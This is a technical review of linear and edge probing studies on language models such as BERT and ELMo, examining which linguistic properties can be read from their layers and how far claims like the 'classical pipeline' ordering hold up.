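The probes on BERT (large) come within about two points of the earlier systems on all five datasets, and within half a point on supertags. This is impressive for a linear probe that classifies one word at a time. The supertag result is the most informative because supertags depend heavily on the rest of the sentence.

The comparison for the Web Treebank is uncertain because Liu and colleagues give two figures for the earlier system. Their main table lists 95.82, almost exactly equal to the linear probe's score, while a table in their appendix lists 96.73, about a point higher than the probe. Their list of sources supports 95.82 but gives no origin for 96.73.

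The earlier systems date from 2016 to 2019, and Liu and colleagues deliberately left out any that used pretrained contextual vectors. The comparison is therefore with what a specialised network could learn mostly from labelled data, and a probe that matches these systems has not necessarily reached the best accuracy possible on the task today.

This choice also helps explain why the probes beat the earlier systems on prepositions. BERT (large) scores 90.13 on the meaning a preposition itself contributes and 79.17 on the role it marks, while the earlier system scored 78.29 and 66.89. The probe benefits from billions of words of pretraining that the earlier system did not have.

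The OpenAI transformer is the weakest of the six encoders. Its best single layer scores 82.69 on supertags, whereas the original ELMo scores 93.31. The two were trained on about the same amount of text, so data quantity does not explain the gap. Training on news text might have helped ELMo on the Wall Street Journal, but ELMo also leads by more than four points on part-of-speech tagging in the Web Treebank. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the OpenAI model's left-to-right training. This fits the case of "with", whose supertag can depend on later words. The model's lowercased text is a better explanation for its score of 58.14 on named entities, since capital letters are a strong clue to names.

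### Where linear probes do poorly

Liu and colleagues tested knowledge of sentence structure by having probes predict the labels of the phrases that contain a word. In "Sarah bought herself a book", "book" is in a noun phrase, within a verb phrase, within a sentence, so its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent labels are NP, VP and S.

| Label to predict | GloVe | BERT (large) | Shortfall removed |
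|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 81.77 | 96.10 | 79% |
| Grandparent | 54.01 | 82.78 | 63% |
| Great-grandparent | 41.21 | 67.90 | 45% |

Context contributes less with each step up the syntax tree. A word's vector contains good information about the phrase around it but much less about the larger phrases that contain that phrase.

The probes also do poorly at identifying conjuncts, the phrases that a word like "and" joins. In "a book and a torn map", these are "a book" and "a torn map". BERT (large) scores 47.76 on this task and GloVe scores 10.53. On named entities, BERT (large) scores 84.44, about seven points below the earlier system's 91.38.

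In grammatical error detection, the probe must find the words that need correcting in essays by learners of English. The original ELMo scores 29.37, well below the earlier system, for which Liu and colleagues again give two figures, 39.83 and 34.76. BERT (large) beats both with 46.46, so the failure lies more with ELMo's vectors than with contextual vectors in general, though even BERT's score is low.

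Context barely helps with coreference, the task of telling whether two expressions refer to the same entity. A probe on the original ELMo's first contextual layer is right 71.33% of the time, compared with 72.89% for its context-free layer 0. Most of this accuracy probably comes from word identity, since two mentions of the same entity often share a name.

### Larger probes and missing information

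A linear probe may score low because the vector lacks the information, or because the vector holds it in a form that the probe cannot use. To distinguish between these explanations, Liu and colleagues trained more powerful probes on the original ELMo.

The MLP probe has 1,024 hidden units and still takes only one word's vector as input. The LSTM probe has 200 hidden units followed by a linear layer, and it reads the sentence's vectors in order, so it can use earlier words when it labels a word. The two probes have nearly the same number of parameters. A much larger network that reads the sentence in both directions provides an estimate of the best possible score.

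| Task | Linear | MLP | Large two-way network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 82.85 | 87.19 | 90.05 |
| Grammatical errors | 29.37 | 47.45 | 48.34 |
| Conjuncts | 38.72 | 55.09 | 87.07 |
| Great-grandparent labels | 67.50 | 78.80 | 90.38 |

Liu and colleagues reasoned that if the linear probe merely lacked capacity, the MLP and the LSTM should help about equally. They found this for named entities and for grammatical errors, where the MLP reached 47.45 and the LSTM 48.90. Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors contain the information needed for these tasks but that a linear probe is too weak to extract it.

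On great-grandparent labels, the MLP reached 78.80 and the LSTM 84.96. The LSTM also did much better on conjuncts. Liu and colleagues concluded that the pretrained encoder does not capture the information needed for these two tasks, because a probe has to learn to build it from context.

However, the LSTM also receives more input. The MLP labels "book" in the Sarah sentence from the vector of "book" alone, while the LSTM also receives the vectors of "Sarah", "bought", "herself" and "a". If the vector of "bought" encodes that it is the main verb, the LSTM can use that information to label "book". ELMo would then have captured the relevant structure, but in a different word's vector. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a word's own vector lacks some of the information, or at least that an MLP of this size cannot extract it.

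The experiment also does not show how much of the LSTM's success comes from ELMo, since an LSTM can learn some syntax from labelled sentences without pretraining. A useful comparison would be the same LSTM trained on GloVe vectors, which contain no information about the sentence. If it did nearly as well, Liu and colleagues would be right that the probe was building the structure itself, but if it did much worse, most of the structure must already have been present across ELMo's vectors.

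The distinction may not matter to someone building a parser, because training a network that reads the whole sentence helps either way. But it matters a lot for claims about what an encoder has learned, because those claims are about the whole set of vectors it produces.

The MLP results also complicate comparisons between encoders. With a linear probe, ELMo trails BERT (large) by 17 points on grammatical errors. With an MLP, ELMo scores 47.45, slightly above BERT's linear score. The linear gap may therefore reflect how the two encoders arrange the information more than how much they contain. Testing this would require an MLP probe on BERT, but Liu and colleagues ran this experiment only on ELMo.

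### Newer models and the Holmes benchmark

Since 2019, researchers have applied the same method to many more models, though only to those whose internal vectors they can access. The broadest comparison is the *Holmes* benchmark (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), which tested 59 language models using linear probes trained on 208 English datasets. The datasets cover 66 linguistic phenomena in morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse.

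The probes did best on morphology and syntax. Waldis and colleagues suggest that morphological and syntactic tasks often depend on nearby words, whereas relating two distant passages requires combining information from a much wider context. Liu and colleagues' results for parent and great-grandparent labels follow the same pattern within syntax. But average scores for different kinds of task are hard to compare, because the tasks differ in the number of labels and the difficulty of the examples.

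Even for a single task, the score depends heavily on the measure. In Holmes, datasets with many labels, such as those for parts of speech, average only about 0.3 out of 1. Holmes uses macro F1, which scores each label separately and weights them all equally, so a rare tag counts as much as "noun". A probe can therefore be 96% accurate on parts of speech and still do poorly on the rarer ones. The Holmes average also covers all 59 models, some of them weak.

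Holmes also compares encoders like BERT with decoders, the left-to-right models behind most current chatbots. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders won 52% of their comparisons with other models, and decoders won 21%. The gap is largest for morphology and syntax. Waldis and colleagues also found that BERT and RoBERTa (a BERT variant with improved training) had higher part-of-speech accuracy on the 20 most common words, such as "the", than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is up to 700 times their size.

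One proposed explanation is that a decoder's vector for "the" depends on where the word occurs. At the start of a text, the model has no earlier words to use as context. The OpenAI transformer has the same limitation, and making a model larger does not remove it.

The size of the gap is less certain, since Holmes probes only the last layer. In a decoder, that layer is used to predict the next word, so it may contain less information about the current one. The last layer can also be a poor choice for encoders. On supertags, BERT (large) falls from 94.28 at its best layer to 87.65 at its last. Comparing best layers would be fairer but would probably not reverse the result, since the OpenAI transformer trailed even at its best layer.

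Within the same family, larger models generally did better. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had mixed effects. Across eleven pairs of tuned and untuned models, the rate of winning comparisons rose by an average of 10% for morphology and 5% for syntax, but fell by 3% for semantics. Individual results varied widely, ranging for morphology from a loss of 8% to a gain of 41%.

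Running Holmes on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about six days of GPU time to compute the vectors and two more to train the probes. Waldis and colleagues therefore created FlashHolmes, which needs about 3% of the computation and gives similar rankings. In February 2026, *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* applied FlashHolmes to small and compressed language models. The original rankings cover 59 models, with Llama 2 and Mixtral among the newest, so they do not describe current systems.

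### Other languages and grammatical errors

Probes can also identify parts of speech accurately in languages other than English. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained MLP probes on RoBERTa and on XLM-R, a similar encoder for 100 languages. On XLM-R, the probes reached 95.5% accuracy for English, 97.4% for Italian and 97.9% for Greek. The treebanks differ, so these figures do not mean that XLM-R represents Greek better than English. With random labels, accuracy was only 63%, which suggests the probe was not simply memorising words.

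Starace and colleagues also tested whether parts of speech are stored separately. They averaged the vectors of all words the probe had labelled as auxiliaries, such as "has" in "has done", and subtracted this average from the vectors of verbs. The probe's accuracy on verbs fell by 53%. Subtracting the average verb from auxiliaries reduced accuracy by only 11%, and subtracting random vectors made little difference. RoBERTa's representations of verbs and auxiliaries therefore overlap, even though the label set treats them as unrelated categories.

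Newer results on grammatical errors look much better than Liu and colleagues' 46.46, but they come from a different task. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo models to recognise grammatical sentences from BLiMP. BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", in which only one is grammatical. On a separate synthetic test set, the probes scored 0.97 or 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging a whole artificial sentence is easier than finding each wrong word in a learner's essay, so these scores do not show that the earlier problem is solved.

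### Probing a model during training

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used linear probes to follow learning in two Pythia decoders, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints between the first training step and step 143,000. The study covers twelve properties, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, named entities and broad classes of noun and verb meaning.

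In the smaller model that Wang and colleagues probed, the median accuracy on Web Treebank parts of speech was 82% across 19 checkpoints. This is not comparable to the 95.80% that Liu and colleagues got from BERT (large) on the same treebank. Wang and colleagues left out punctuation, which is easy to tag. Ten of their checkpoints also come from the first 512 steps, so the median reflects a model that had barely started training.

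The probes needed few labels. With one sixty-fourth of the training data, fewer than 3,000 words, the median accuracy was still 72%.

For two other properties, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the syntax tree, the probes learned random labels fixed for each word better than they learned the real ones. This was true at every checkpoint in both models, so a word's identity was easier to read from its vector than its position in the sentence's structure.

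Wang and colleagues also probed for statistics of the text, and these show how an impressive score can hide a weak component. When a word $c$ follows the words $a$ and $b$, its log-probability given both of them splits exactly into three parts:

$$\log p(c \mid a, b) = \log p(c) + \log \frac{p(c \mid b)}{p(c)} + \log \frac{p(c \mid a, b)}{p(c \mid b)}.$$

The first part measures how common the word is. The second measures how much the previous word changes its probability, and the third measures how much the word before that changes it further. In the larger model, the best linear probe for the total reached an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) of 0.764. The probes for the separate parts reached 0.886, 0.625 and 0.179. A probe can therefore predict the total fairly well while recovering very little about the effect of the word two places back. Part-of-speech scores can also be high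 when a probe recovers little about context, since the word alone determines most of the labels.

A probe for subject-verb agreement raises a similar problem. It predicts whether a verb will be singular or plural from the text before it, in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", where a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. The probe reached about 93% accuracy, but a rule that uses only the last word before the verb gets 84.7%, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. The rule probably works because every sentence in this dataset contains such a noun, so if the last word is a singular noun, the subject is likely to be plural. Only the remaining eight points or so are evidence that the vector represents more than the last word.

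The study's main question was when training acts on the directions that a probe reads. Let $U$ hold the $k$ directions that a probe uses in a space of $d$ dimensions, and let $g$ be the gradient of the next-word loss with respect to the model's vector. The gradient shows which changes to the vector would most affect the loss. Wang and colleagues computed

$$E = \log_2 \left( \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2} \Big/ \frac{k}{d} \right),$$

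which compares the share of the gradient along the probe's directions with the share expected for random directions. A value of 1 means twice the random share. They then subtracted the value for a probe trained on random labels and called the result Concept Energy.

Concept Energy was positive in about 90% of measurements from step 64 onward, so the loss is usually more sensitive to these directions than memorised word identities would explain. Its first clear peak came before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. Part of speech was an exception in both. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that point preceded the probe's fastest improvement for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model. They warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model relies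 on a property.

### How broad the evidence is

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models published up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probing, 85% reported recovering syntactic information from the models. The rest had mixed results or failed.

This figure is a count of researchers' own verdicts, not a measure of accuracy, and the studies share no common threshold for success. Graichen and colleagues note that journals and conferences publish positive results more readily, which probably raises the figure. Weak baselines would also raise it. But the result has been repeated so often that publication bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

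There are many studies, but they cover a narrow range of languages and models. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles, and 91% include it. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review, or 58% with its variants included. Most studies examine either encoders or decoders, and only 13% compare the two.

When Waldis and colleagues surveyed 274 probing studies for their Holmes benchmark, they already found gaps in which models had been tested on which tasks. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks, but had tried part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, on only 23% of the models. A shared benchmark could fix this, but few researchers have adopted one. Only 42 of the articles in Graichen and colleagues' review used any benchmark, and just one used Holmes.

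The number of probing studies on BERT-like models in the review also fell, from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, which Graichen and colleagues link to growing awareness of the method's limits. As a result, most of what linear probes have established about grammar concerns English and a family of encoders from 2018 and 2019. There is much less evidence about current decoders, and the decoders in Holmes and the Pythia study are years behind the strongest models in use.

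## Differences between layers

Researchers can train a separate probe on each layer of an encoder and plot accuracy against depth. They often take the curve to show where the model represents a property. One bold claim based on such curves is that BERT processes a sentence in the same order as a traditional language-processing program, which starts by identifying parts of speech and ends by working out which expressions refer to the same thing.

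Each point on the curve of scores across layers comes from a different probe, trained from scratch on one layer's vectors. If the score rises from one layer to the next, a probe of that type can recover the label more easily from the higher layer. That layer may have brought in information from other words or rearranged information that the word's vector already contained. If the score falls, the label has become harder to extract, but the information may still be there in another form.

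### Translation encoders

Belinkov and colleagues compared a syntactic task with a semantic one. They trained systems on two million sentences from United Nations documents to translate English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. Each system had a four-layer LSTM encoder that read the English from left to right. They then froze the encoders and trained MLP probes, with one hidden layer of 500 units, to predict semantic tags and Penn Treebank parts of speech.

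| Layer | Parts of speech, Arabic system | Semantic tags, Arabic system | Parts of speech, average of five | Semantic tags, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 | 81.9 | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| 1 | 92.4 | 87.9 | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| 3 | 92.0 | 87.8 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 92.1 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 88.2 |

Most of the improvement comes at layer 1, the first layer with any context. After that, the two tasks differ slightly. Part-of-speech accuracy peaks at layer 1 in the Arabic, Russian and Chinese systems, but at layer 4 in the Spanish and French ones. Semantic tagging accuracy is higher at layer 4 than at layer 1 in every system except the Chinese one, where the two layers are equal. In the Arabic system, for example, it rises from 87.9 at layer 1 to 88.3 at layer 4.

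These gains are small but statistically significant. The semantic test set has about 265,500 tokens, so 0.4 points is roughly a thousand tokens. The significance test accounts for the choice of test sentences, but it does not show whether the gain would remain if the translation system were retrained. The same pattern appeared in four of the five systems, which is reassuring.

Layer 4 improved most over layer 1 on words and punctuation that connect parts of a text. In a sentence about a candidate who was "not eligible to run because he holds U.S. citizenship", the layer 1 probe gave "because" a tag normally used for prepositions, while the layer 4 probe correctly labelled it as introducing a clause. Layer 4 was also better at distinguishing roles from concepts and at tagging events and tense. It was worse at modality, perhaps because a probe can memorise the few words involved, such as "must"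 and "not". The two layers did not differ significantly on names.

Errors in the machine-made labels make the comparison between layers less reliable. Belinkov and colleagues looked at the first three cases of "and" where the layer 1 probe matched the label and the layer 4 probe did not. In two of them, the label was wrong and the layer 4 probe was right. They also found a case where the layer 4 probe was probably marked correct for matching a wrong label.

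They suggest that semantic tags benefit from higher layers because layer 1 has access to context through only one hidden layer. Their results for shallower systems make this doubtful. Semantic-tagging accuracy averaged 88.5 at layer 1 of the two-layer encoders, higher than the 88.2 at layer 4 of the four-layer encoders. Access to context on both sides of a word mattered far more than depth. Replacing the left-to-right encoder with a bidirectional one raised accuracy by three to four points.

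### ELMo and BERT

Liu and colleagues tested every layer of their six encoders with linear probes. In both recurrent ELMo models, the first recurrent layer scores best on all four labelling tasks. In the 4-layer ELMo, accuracy falls from 93.81 at layer 1 to 90.67 at layer 4 for supertags, and from 94.18 to 91.90 for semantic tags. The translation encoders are also LSTMs, but their semantic-tag scores rose towards the top layer, so depth alone does not determine which layer suits semantic tagging. The difference could come from the training task or from the probes, which were linear for ELMo and MLPs for the translation encoders.

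The curves for BERT (base) rise steeply, level off in the middle and then decline a little.

| Layer | Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | Semantic tags | Chunking (F1) | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.99 | 82.25 | 69.86 | 71.45 |
| 2 | 95.76 | 92.23 | 86.64 | 88.43 |
| 4 | 96.57 | 93.38 | 90.64 | 91.41 |
| 6 | 96.95 | 93.72 | 92.29 | 93.14 |
| 7 | 96.92 | 93.62 | 92.64 | 93.51 |
| 8 | 96.80 | 93.37 | 92.11 | 93.67 |
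| 10 | 96.54 | 92.90 | 91.30 | 93.25 |
| 12 | 96.09 | 92.34 | 89.38 | 92.21 |

Probing performance peaks at layer 6 for parts of speech and semantic tags, layer 7 for chunks and layer 8 for supertags. This order is only weak evidence of a progression from simple to complex, because the curves are nearly flat around their peaks. Using layer 7 for all four tasks would lower performance by at most 0.16 points on any of them. On the Web Treebank, the peak for parts of speech moves to layer 8, a shift as large as the largest difference between tasks.

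Semantic tags peak two layers before supertags, which are purely syntactic, so the peaks do not run from syntax to meaning. One reason may be that the machine-made semantic tags overlap with parts of speech.

By layer 2, BERT (base) has made 83% of its total gain on parts of speech and 76% of its total gain on supertags. The contrast in the lower layers seems clearer in points because supertags have much further to rise. At layer 2, the encoder is 1.2 points below its best on parts of speech and 5.2 points below its best on supertags.

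The decline in the last layers of BERT (large) is too big to dismiss in this way. Supertag accuracy is still 93.06 at layer 20, and most of its drop comes after that. Chunking performance falls by more than ten points between its best layer and the last.

### Layers and the training objective

Liu and colleagues suggest that top layers do worse on probing tasks because these layers specialise in predicting words, which is all that pretraining rewards. Features that help with other tasks are a by-product, and since each vector has a fixed size, they reason that specialising leaves less room for these features.

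They tested this by treating language modelling as another probing task. For each layer of the three ELMo models, they kept the vectors frozen and trained new softmax classifiers to predict the next and previous words. They trained on 6.2 million tokens of news text and evaluated on 1.6 million. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct word, so lower values mean better predictions.

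In the recurrent models, perplexity and probing accuracy both fell towards the top layer, as the explanation predicts. In the ELMo transformer, the top layer again gave the lowest perplexity, but there was no steady trend across the layers below it. Liu and colleagues concluded that layers trade off general features against features specific to the training task.

Some results do not fit this pattern. Layers 1 and 2 of the 4-layer ELMo had very similar perplexities, but supertag accuracy fell by 1.3 points from layer 1 to layer 2. The OpenAI transformer's last layer, which directly predicts the next word, is its best single layer for supertags, though it beats layer 7 by less than 0.1 points. A supertag specifies what a word needs on its right, so it may be useful for predicting the next word. If so, specialising in next-word prediction should hurt performance on some tasks and improve it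 on others.

The test is also correlational. Depth changes along with perplexity, so something else about upper layers could be lowering the probing scores. Liu and colleagues ran the test only on ELMo, so it does not show that the steep decline in BERT (large) has the same cause.

### Edge probing

Labelling single words leaves out much of what a sentence expresses, such as who did what to whom. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing to test for such relations with one kind of classifier. The experimenter gives the probe one or two spans of words, and the probe predicts a label for the span or for the relation between the two. In "Sarah bought herself a book", for example, the spans could be "bought" and "a book", and the label would mark the book as the thing bought.

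Like Liu and colleagues' single-word probes, the probe has no direct access to the rest of the sentence. It combines the vectors inside each span into one, using a learned weighted average, and passes the result to an MLP. The spans are always given, so the probe has to label "a book" but not find where the phrase begins and ends, which makes the task easier than full parsing.

The eight tasks are parts of speech, phrase types, grammatical dependencies, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, semantic proto-roles and relation classification. Proto-roles are finer properties of a participant, such as whether someone who pushes something is aware of doing so. Relation classification covers relations such as cause and effect.

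Tenney and colleagues compared two ways of feeding representations from BERT and the OpenAI transformer to these probes. One used a scalar mix of all layers, and the other used the top layer concatenated with the context-free word vectors. The scalar mix scored one to three F1 points higher on average, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the top layer of a transformer is rarely the best.

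### The pipeline claim

A traditional language-processing system is a pipeline of separate programs, each using the output of earlier ones. It might tag parts of speech, then parse the sentence, find names, assign semantic roles and finally resolve coreference. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) uses edge probing to argue that BERT's layers represent these steps in the same order.

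They defined two measures. The centre of gravity comes from a probe with a scalar mix of all $L$ layers. If $s^{(\ell)}$ is the weight that the probe learns for layer $\ell$, the centre of gravity is

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s^{(\ell)},$$

which is the average position of the layers that the probe relies on.

The second measure, the expected layer, comes from cumulative scoring. They trained a series of probes, where probe $\ell$ has a scalar mix of layers 0 to $\ell$ only. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is $\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(\ell) - \mathrm{Score}(\ell-1)$, and the expected layer is

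$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

Suppose a probe on a three-layer encoder scores 80 using layer 0 alone, then 90, 92 and 94 as it gains access to each further layer. The gains are 10, 2 and 2, so the expected layer is $(10 + 4 + 6)/14 \approx 1.4$. This is low because most of the gain comes at layer 1, although the hardest examples need layer 3.

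Across the layers of BERT (large), parts of speech came first, followed by phrase types, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues report this order for both measures and a similar one for BERT (base). Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across most of the network. For proto-roles and relation classification, the mixing weights were close to uniform.

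In BERT (large), however, gains were highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that the probes get many examples right early because shallow cues are enough, while harder examples need later layers. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score.

Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through BERT (base). In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Once the probes for semantic roles identified it as the thing being "smoked" (beaten), the label changed to an organisation, meaning the sports team. They take this as a sign that BERT can revise a lower-level decision using higher-level information. But each layer's label comes from a separately trained probe, so the example shows that the evidence available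 to the probes changed, not that BERT made one decision and then corrected it.

Tenney and colleagues call the work exploratory, and note that it covers only one encoder.

### Small gaps and spread-out gains

Liu and colleagues probed each layer of BERT (large) separately, so their results can be used to check the claimed order. For several tasks, the table gives the best layer and the scores at that layer, layer 16 and the last layer.

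| Task | Best layer | Best score | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic tags | 13 | 93.83 | 93.61 | 88.26 |
| Parts of speech, Penn Treebank | 13 and 14 | 96.73 | 96.67 | 92.60 |
| Chunking (F1) | 14 | 93.64 | 93.14 | 83.30 |
| CCG supertags | 16 | 94.28 | 94.28 | 87.65 |
| Named entities | 17 | 84.44 | 84.34 | 74.83 |
| Coreference | 21 | 81.14 | 75.15 | 79.35 |

Parts of speech come early and coreference comes last, consistent with the pipeline claim. But for every task except coreference, accuracy at layer 16 is within half a point of accuracy at the best layer. The only large difference is the late peak for coreference, where accuracy rises from 75.93 at layer 17 to 80.47 at layer 19. This peak does not appear in BERT (base), where coreference accuracy stays between about 75 and 77 at every layer.

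Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested whether BERT's layers follow the order of the classical pipeline. Across the eight edge-probing tasks, a task's place in the pipeline correlated very strongly with its expected layer ($r = 0.933$) but not significantly with its centre of gravity ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$), so support for the pipeline depends on the choice of measure.

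How gains are spread across layers could also explain the strong correlation. If a task improves by the same amount at each of 24 layers, its expected layer is 12.5. A task that improves mainly in the first few layers has a much lower expected layer, even if both tasks start improving at layer 1. Niu and colleagues note that the largest gain comes within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at the first layer for six. The semantic tasks have higher expected layers partly because their smaller gains continue over more layers.

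They argue that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. Tenney and colleagues reported a similar spread. The two groups disagree over whether this amounts to a pipeline, a word that suggests stages that finish one after another, which neither measure can establish.

Niu and colleagues also object that layer numbers only give an order, so averaging them is a statistical mistake. This objection seems less serious, since an average position can still be a useful summary, and they themselves treat a task's rank in the pipeline as a number when they compute correlations.

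A more damaging problem is that adding a layer sometimes lowers a probe's score. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to the probe overfitting to distracting features of the training data. These negative gains distort the expected layer. If the three-layer encoder scored 80, 90, 94 and 92, the gains would be 10, 4 and −2, and the expected layer would be $(10 + 8 - 6)/12 = 1$, even though layer 2 added four points.

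Niu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, who concluded that BERT encodes surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Jawahar and colleagues used ten sentence-level tasks. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9. For verb tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differ by just 0.3 points. Only the surface tasks, such as recovering a sentence's length, clearly peak in lower layers.

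The GridLoc probe learns separate layer weights for each sentence. On the same ten tasks, it again placed surface tasks in lower layers but hardly separated syntactic tasks from semantic ones. The rank correlation with the claimed order (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The weights also varied between sentences, and retraining the probe from a different random starting point could change them substantially.

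### The effect of context length

Tasks differ in how many words an example spans, and this could affect the expected layer regardless of what the task tests. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) examined this in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, using BERT (base) and seven of the edge-probing tasks, leaving out parts of speech. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the start of its first span to the end of its last. This is the length of a name, or the distance between the two words in a dependency.

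The expected layer rose with context length for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification, so differences in context length can reverse the order of two tasks. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared dependencies with named entities of similar length, dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range. But if all the dependencies span nine words or more and all the names span three to five, dependencies have the higher expected layer because of the examples in the dataset rather than the kind of task.

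Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths. Most of the 5,040 possible orders never occur, and some of the 196 require unrealistic mixes, but real datasets do differ in length. When they gave pairs of tasks the same distribution of lengths, some pairs switched places, one difference in expected layer shrank by 86%, and another changed by 1.24 layers, which is a lot in a 12-layer model.

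Some researchers recommend comparing tasks separately at each context length. Few findings about layers control for context length in this way. Liu and colleagues' finding that coreference performance peaks in late layers does not, even though the two expressions can be far apart.

Liu and colleagues doubt that higher layers exist to represent higher-level meaning. They think it more likely that these layers contain some semantic information because it happens to help with predicting words.

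### Middle layers and the growth of syntactic structure

The broad finding that syntax is easiest to extract from the middle layers of a transformer has held up better than the finer ordering of tasks. Graichen and colleagues recorded which layers gave the best results for syntax in 56 probing studies, and the middle layers were the most common. They cite Skean and colleagues (2025) as one of the earlier groups to observe this. The studies usually describe syntactic information as stronger in the middle, without claiming that it is absent elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues also point out that studies define "middle" and "upper" layers differently, so the count is approximate.

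A newer approach tracks parts of a single sentence's structure across layers, which avoids comparing tasks with different labels and scores. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tests whether BERT represents the structure inside phrases at earlier layers than the links between those phrases and the main verb. In "The concert caused a major stir", the phrases are "The concert" and "a major stir", and the links connect "caused" to "concert" and "stir".

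The method uses a structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ such that the distance

$$d(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert$$

approximates the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the sentence's dependency tree. The experimenter can then rebuild a tree by joining up the words with the shortest total distance. Repeating this with a scalar mix of layers 0 to $\ell$, for each $\ell$, gives an expected layer for each part of the tree.

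The data were 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees produced by a parsing program. In both sizes of BERT, the main-verb links had a higher expected layer than the links inside phrases, for all four sentence patterns tested. In GPT-2, a left-to-right model, the two kinds of link had similar expected layers. Therefore, not all transformers build from small phrases up to the whole clause.

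The distance between linked words could explain part of BERT's result. Links inside a phrase usually join nearby words, while the main verb can be several words from its object, and the comparison does not control for this difference. But the same difference exists in GPT-2's sentences, so distance cannot be the whole explanation unless it affects the two models differently.

*Derivational Probing* also relates this order to errors in subject-verb agreement, using sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT (base) preferred the correct verb in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT (large) in 983. When BERT (base) got a sentence wrong, the main-verb links tended to form earlier than when it got one right, while in BERT (large) they tended to form later. The study suggests that the best time to form them is somewhere in between. This is still a hypothesis, because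 the models made only 16 and 17 errors and showed opposite patterns.

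## Transfer between tasks

Researchers call a representation transferable when it is useful for tasks other than the encoder's own training task. This can mean that one set of frozen vectors serves many tasks, that training on one task helps with another, or that a pretrained encoder is a good starting point for fine-tuning. An encoder can be transferable in one sense but not another, so each needs separate evidence.

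### Frozen vectors for many tasks

Liu and colleagues measure transferability by how well frozen vectors perform across a range of probing tasks. On the ten tasks for which they list an earlier system, linear probes on the best layer of BERT (large) average 85.07, compared with 81.58 for the original ELMo, 75.01 for the OpenAI transformer and 59.94 for GloVe. The earlier systems, each designed for one task, average 83.44. BERT's lead over them comes entirely from the grammatical error task and the two preposition tasks.

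These averages use the best layer for each task, so they could overstate how well the vectors from any single layer work across tasks. The effect is small, as layer 16 of BERT (large) alone averages 84.62 on the same ten tasks.

### Twelve training objectives

BERT and ELMo differ from GloVe in architecture, training text and objective, so their scores don't show that language modelling makes vectors transferable. Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the objective by training twelve encoders with the original ELMo architecture on the same roughly one million words of the Penn Treebank. One learned to predict the next and previous words, and the other eleven learned from linguistic labels for that text, such as parts of speech, chunks or supertags.

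They then froze the encoders and trained linear probes for nine target tasks on other datasets. The targets were parts of speech and two dependency tasks on the Web Treebank, semantic tags, two preposition tasks, named entities, grammatical errors and coreference. The table gives the average over the nine targets for probes that used a scalar mix of layers. "Dependency links" means deciding whether one word depends on another, and "dependency labels" means naming the relation between two linked words.

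| Training task of the encoder | Average score |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | 66.49 |
| Dependency labels | 66.07 |
| CCG supertags | 66.06 |
| Parts of speech | 65.13 |
| Grandparent labels | 64.96 |
| Semantic dependency labels | 64.67 |
| Parent labels | 64.31 |
| Chunks | 63.96 |
| Great-grandparent labels | 63.81 |
| Dependency links | 62.43 |
| Semantic dependency links | 59.84 |
| Conjuncts | 56.92 |
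| None (random weights) | 54.42 |

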